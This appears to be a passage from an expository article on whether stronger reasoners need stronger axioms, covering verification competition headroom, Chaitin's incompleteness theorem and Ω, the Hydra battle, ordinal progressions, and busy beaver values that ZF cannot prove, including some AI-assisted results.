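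The teams also know the tasks in advance. Before the final evaluation, they can repeatedly submit new versions of their tools, study the results and correct errors. The organisers carried out 7.5 million runs in this training phase of the 2026 competition, seven times as many as in the final evaluation. The published rates are therefore probably higher than the same tools would achieve on unfamiliar programs of the same kind.

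Because every task must have a known answer, the competition can help show how much headroom remains, meaning the unsolved instances that a stronger reasoner could settle without new axioms. In 2026, at most 9,612 of the 36,402 tasks (26%) were left unsolved by every tool. Someone already had grounds for the expected answer to each of them, perhaps from a proof, a test that exposed a fault or the way the program was constructed, so a better tool should be able to solve nearly all of them. But a program that searches for a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture could not become a task, because nobody knows the expected answer. Even a tool that solved every task might make no progress on such programs.

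## Whether a stronger reasoner needs stronger axioms

If nobody can prove that a program runs forever, it may be because nobody has had the right idea or because the usual axioms allow no proof. A stronger reasoner could supply the idea, but it could not find a proof that the axioms don't allow.

Here, a theory consists of axioms and rules of proof from which a program can list all the theorems. Examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers and allows proof by induction, and the much stronger ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In 1931, Gödel showed that such a theory, if consistent, cannot prove every true statement about whole numbers and cannot prove its own consistency.

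### Chaitin's theorem

In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin found a version of incompleteness that involves a definite number. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that prints x. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits has a complexity below n − 10.

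Chaitin's theorem states that for every consistent theory T that can check finite calculations, there is a number c such that T proves no statement of the form "K(x) > c". The statement is nevertheless true for all but finitely many strings. The proof uses the same idea as Lynch's argument about incompressible strings:

1. Choose c and write a program P that lists the theorems of T. When P finds one of the form "K(x) > c", it prints x and stops.
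2. P consists of a fixed part, which includes the axioms and rules of T, and the number c. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, choose c = 11,000. Writing this number takes 14 bits, so P is shorter than c bits.
3. Suppose P stops and prints x. Then a program shorter than c bits prints x, so K(x) is less than c.
4. P's run is a finite calculation, which T can check. T therefore proves that K(x) is less than c, although it has also proved "K(x) > c".
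5. A consistent theory cannot do this, so P never stops, and T proves no statement of this form.

The usual proofs assume that the theorems of T are true. Harvey Friedman stated the theorem assuming only that T is consistent, and Raatikainen (2001) then conceded on a logic mailing list that this is enough.

### The halting probability

Chaitin also defined the halting probability, Ω, for a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. If a coin toss decides each bit until the bits form a complete program, Ω is the probability that this produces a program that halts. Each halting program of k bits contributes 1/2<sup>k</sup> to Ω.

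The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of at most n bits halt. We run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that stop, until the total reaches the number given by the n digits. The programs still running will add less than 1/2<sup>n</sup> in total, so none of those with at most n bits can halt.

This also means that no program much shorter than n bits can print those n digits, by the argument Bienvenu and colleagues used for the number of halting programs.

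Suppose a theory correctly determined infinitely many digits of Ω. A program could search the theory's proofs until it had found a million of these digits, the last at position m. To print the first m digits, the program would then need to contain only the other m − 1,000,000. If omitting a million digits is not enough for a contradiction, omitting a larger number is. A theory whose theorems about numbers are true can therefore determine only finitely many digits of Ω.

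Ω depends on the programming language. In *A Version of Ω for which ZFC cannot Predict a Single Bit*, Solovay (1999) constructed a language for which ZFC cannot determine any digit of Ω. Calude (2002) showed that the first digit of Ω for such a language is 0, although ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that what ZFC proves about whole numbers is true.

Raatikainen rejects some writers' claim that the theorem about Ω is the strongest possible form of incompleteness, because anyone who could solve the halting problem could also calculate Ω. Harder problems, such as whether a program terminates on every input, would remain undecidable even for someone who could solve the halting problem.

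### Does c measure the strength of a theory?

Chaitin thought so, writing that if one has "ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem", the theorem does not follow from the axioms. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) argues that this interpretation of Chaitin's theorem is false. It builds on an objection by Michiel van Lambalgen, who pointed out that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between PA and ZF share the same smallest possible value of c, the constant in the theorem.

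Raatikainen numbers all Turing machines and measures the complexity of x by the number of the first machine that prints x. He then shows that the smallest c is the number of the first machine that never halts although T cannot prove this. T cannot rule out that this machine prints x, so T cannot prove that the complexity of x is greater than the machine's number.

The value of c therefore depends on the order of the list. Raatikainen constructs one list that starts with a machine that runs forever, although ZFC cannot prove that it does. With this list, c is 0 for ZFC and for every weaker theory that includes basic arithmetic. He starts another list with a huge number of machines that obviously print nothing, which makes c as large as he likes.

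Raatikainen grants that such lists are bizarre, but he sees no reason to prefer any particular list, and he has an argument that works for all of them. He starts with Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory without induction, and adds true axioms stating that particular machines never halt. These axioms cover every non-halting machine on the list up to and including the first that second-order arithmetic cannot prove never halts. The resulting theory has a larger c than second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, but the new theory proves hardly any interesting theorems.

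Chaitin's idea is partly right. In a fixed language, a theory with a short description has a small c, because the program P in the proof is then short. But a theory with a long description can still be weak. A million complicated equations of the form n = n prove less than the single axiom that everything equals itself. *On Chaitin’s Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) tries to make the principle hold by weighing theories and theorems in other ways, and reports that earlier attempts found no satisfactory way to weigh them.

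### The Hydra battle and better measures of strength

Logicians more often compare theories by consistency strength. One theory is stronger than another in this sense if it proves the other consistent, as ZF does for PA.

In 1982, Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris described a game that illustrates two further measures. A hydra is a tree whose heads are the ends of its branches. Hercules cuts off one head per turn. If the head grew directly from the root, nothing else happens. Otherwise, on turn n, the hydra grows n new copies of the neck that carried the head, along with everything still attached to that neck.

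Suppose the hydra starts as one neck with a few heads, and Hercules always attacks a neck with as few heads as possible:

| Heads at the start | Cuts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 22,539,988,369,405 |

Hercules wins whatever order he chooses. For the hydra with three heads, we can list the number of necks with three heads, then with two, with one and with none. Each cut lowers one of these numbers and can raise only the next one, so the list decreases in dictionary order, which makes it a lexicographic ranking function.

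Taller hydras need lists of lists, and so on. Ordinals extend the whole numbers to describe such orders. The first infinite ordinal is ω, pairs correspond to ordinals below ω<sup>2</sup>, and nested lists lead to ω<sup>ω</sup>, ω<sup>ω<sup>ω</sup></sup> and beyond. The first ordinal above all these towers is ε<sub>0</sub>. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent if no sequence of ordinals below ε<sub>0</sub> goes down forever. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that there is no such sequence below ε<sub>0</sub>, but it can prove this for each smaller ordinal. Logicians therefore call ε<sub>0</sub> the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA. ZF easily proves that Hercules beats every hydra. PA can prove that he beats any particular hydra, but Kirby and Paris showed that it can't prove he beats them all.

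Another measure of a theory's strength is which functions it proves total, meaning that a program computing the function always returns an answer. With a suitable strategy for Hercules, the number of cuts grows faster than every function that PA proves total. This measure can disagree with consistency strength. If ZF is consistent, adding this fact to PA as an axiom greatly raises its consistency strength, but the extended theory proves no more functions total than PA does.

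### Adding axioms one after another

A natural axiom to add to a theory we trust is that the theory is consistent, which Gödel's theorem shows it cannot prove itself. The enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so we can repeat the step. Turing studied such progressions in 1939. After T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, ... comes a theory that combines them all, and the process continues through larger ordinals.

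Turing proved that for every program that never halts, some progression proves that it never halts just after the first infinite step. The proof uses a trick in how the axioms are listed. To combine infinitely many theories, we need a program L that lists their axioms. Given any program M, we can write L so that it lists the usual axioms as long as M keeps running. If M ever halts, L adds the axiom that its own list is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem makes the list inconsistent. The next theory in the progression has the axiom that the list is consistent, so it proves that M never halts. But we must already know that M never halts to know that L lists the intended axioms, so this isn't a way around undecidability.

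Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that a stronger kind of step leads to every true statement about whole numbers. Roughly, each step adds the principle that if the theory proves a statement for each number separately, the statement holds for all numbers. Here too, no program can list the safe progressions, because it could then list every truth of arithmetic, which no program can do. A program can keep adding axioms by a fixed recipe, but the result is another theory with its own gaps. To go beyond that theory, a person or machine needs some other reason to believe the next axiom.

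### Busy beaver values that ZF cannot prove

A Turing machine can go through all proofs in ZF and halt if it finds a contradiction. Suppose this machine has n states and ZF proves that S(n), the longest run of any halting n-state machine, is some number k. ZF can also prove that the machine is still running after k steps, and therefore that it never halts. ZF would then have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

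The difficulty is to make the machine small. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example. It relied on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists later machines, including these:

| States | Date | Found by | Linked formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
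| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | No |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | No |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | No |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | No |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Yes |

Blanchard and colleagues listed the value of S(748) as unprovable in ZF and described the claims for 636 and 432 states as pending verification. Neither claim had a linked formal proof by early November 2026, but the 215-state machine has made both unnecessary. Adding unused states to it gives a machine of any larger size, so ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) for any n ≥ 215.

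The axiom of choice makes no difference, because ZF can prove that a machine never halts whenever ZFC can. Even much stronger axioms raise the limit only a little. Matthew House built a 493-state machine whose halting can't be decided in ZFC, even with an added axiom about very large infinite sets. But a single busy beaver value would be an extremely powerful axiom. PA could prove that ZF is consistent if it had the true value of S(215) as an axiom.

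The value of S(5) has been proved, so the first value beyond ZF lies between S(6) and S(215). The upper limit of that range recently fell from 432 to 215 because of more compact programs, which is little evidence of where the true limit is. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of S(10). After extremely long six-state runs were discovered in 2025, he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether ZFC might already fail at 7, 8 or 9 states. Those runs are weak evidence for this because the machines halt, and any theory that can represent a calculation step by step can in principle prove that a halting machine halts.

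### Do the axioms matter in practice?

The first machine in the table encodes a statement that Friedman devised for the purpose, and the others search for contradictions. No machine that first arose in another context is known to need axioms beyond ZF. Calude and Thompson describe ZF with first-order logic as a satisfactory basis for essentially all current mathematics, and ZF also suffices for the proof of S(5).

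An extra axiom in a formal proof is often a known theorem that nobody has formalised yet. A proof about one six-state machine used the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, a refinement of Alan Baker's bound for sums of logarithms. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for September 2026, contributors then avoided the theorem and formalised the result without new axioms.

Nobody has proved that ZF can't decide whether Antihydra halts. Such a proof would show that Antihydra never halts, because if it did, its finite run could be written out as a proof in ZF.

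The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is also a halting question. A preprint by Joseph Shunia presents a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a claimed proof in Lean, which he had found with Claude. The Standard's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math's greatest riddle* reported that outside experts had not yet reviewed it. According to Portfolio's *Történelmi pillanat* (2026), Andrew Sutherland then checked it on his own computer and saw confirmations from at least three other mathematicians. If the proof is correct and uses only Lean's standard axioms, the hypothesis stayed open for more than 160 years because no one had found the argument, not because a proof required new axioms.

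Lean's axioms go beyond ZFC. *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10* (SnO2WMaN, 2025) reports a Lean proof that ZFC is consistent. Lean can therefore in principle prove that the machine with 215 states never halts, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts ZF, because Lean's axioms are even stronger.

Stronger axioms can also make proofs of some statements that a theory already proves much shorter, as Gödel observed in 1936. According to a general version of his speed-up theorem, if we add to a theory T an axiom A that T can't prove, then no computable function bounds the length of a statement's shortest proof in T in terms of the length of its shortest proof with A.

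To see why, suppose there were such a limit. For any statement B, the axiom A gives a very short proof of "A or B". If T also proved "A or B", it would have a proof below some length we could calculate, so a program could decide whether T proves it by checking all proofs up to that length. But T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T and the denial of A, and no algorithm can decide what follows from a consistent theory of this kind.

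For example, let N be an exponential tower of ten 2s, and consider the statement that ZF has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than N symbols. If we assume that ZF is consistent, the proof takes one line. ZF can prove the statement without that assumption, but Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such proofs are far too long to write down. A new axiom could therefore give a reasoner a short proof of something that ZF can prove only in principle. However, new definitions and lemmas can also shorten proofs enormously without new assumptions.

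Programs can use principles beyond PA without discovering them. In 2013, Sarah Winkler, Harald Zankl and Aart Middeldorp had a program prove that a set of rewrite rules for Goodstein sequences terminates. These sequences of whole numbers always reach 0, but PA cannot prove it. The program also proved termination for Hélène Touzet's encoding of the Hydra battle. Its developers accepted the principle that ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the program only had to search for a suitable ranking function with ordinal values, much as other termination provers search for linear ones.
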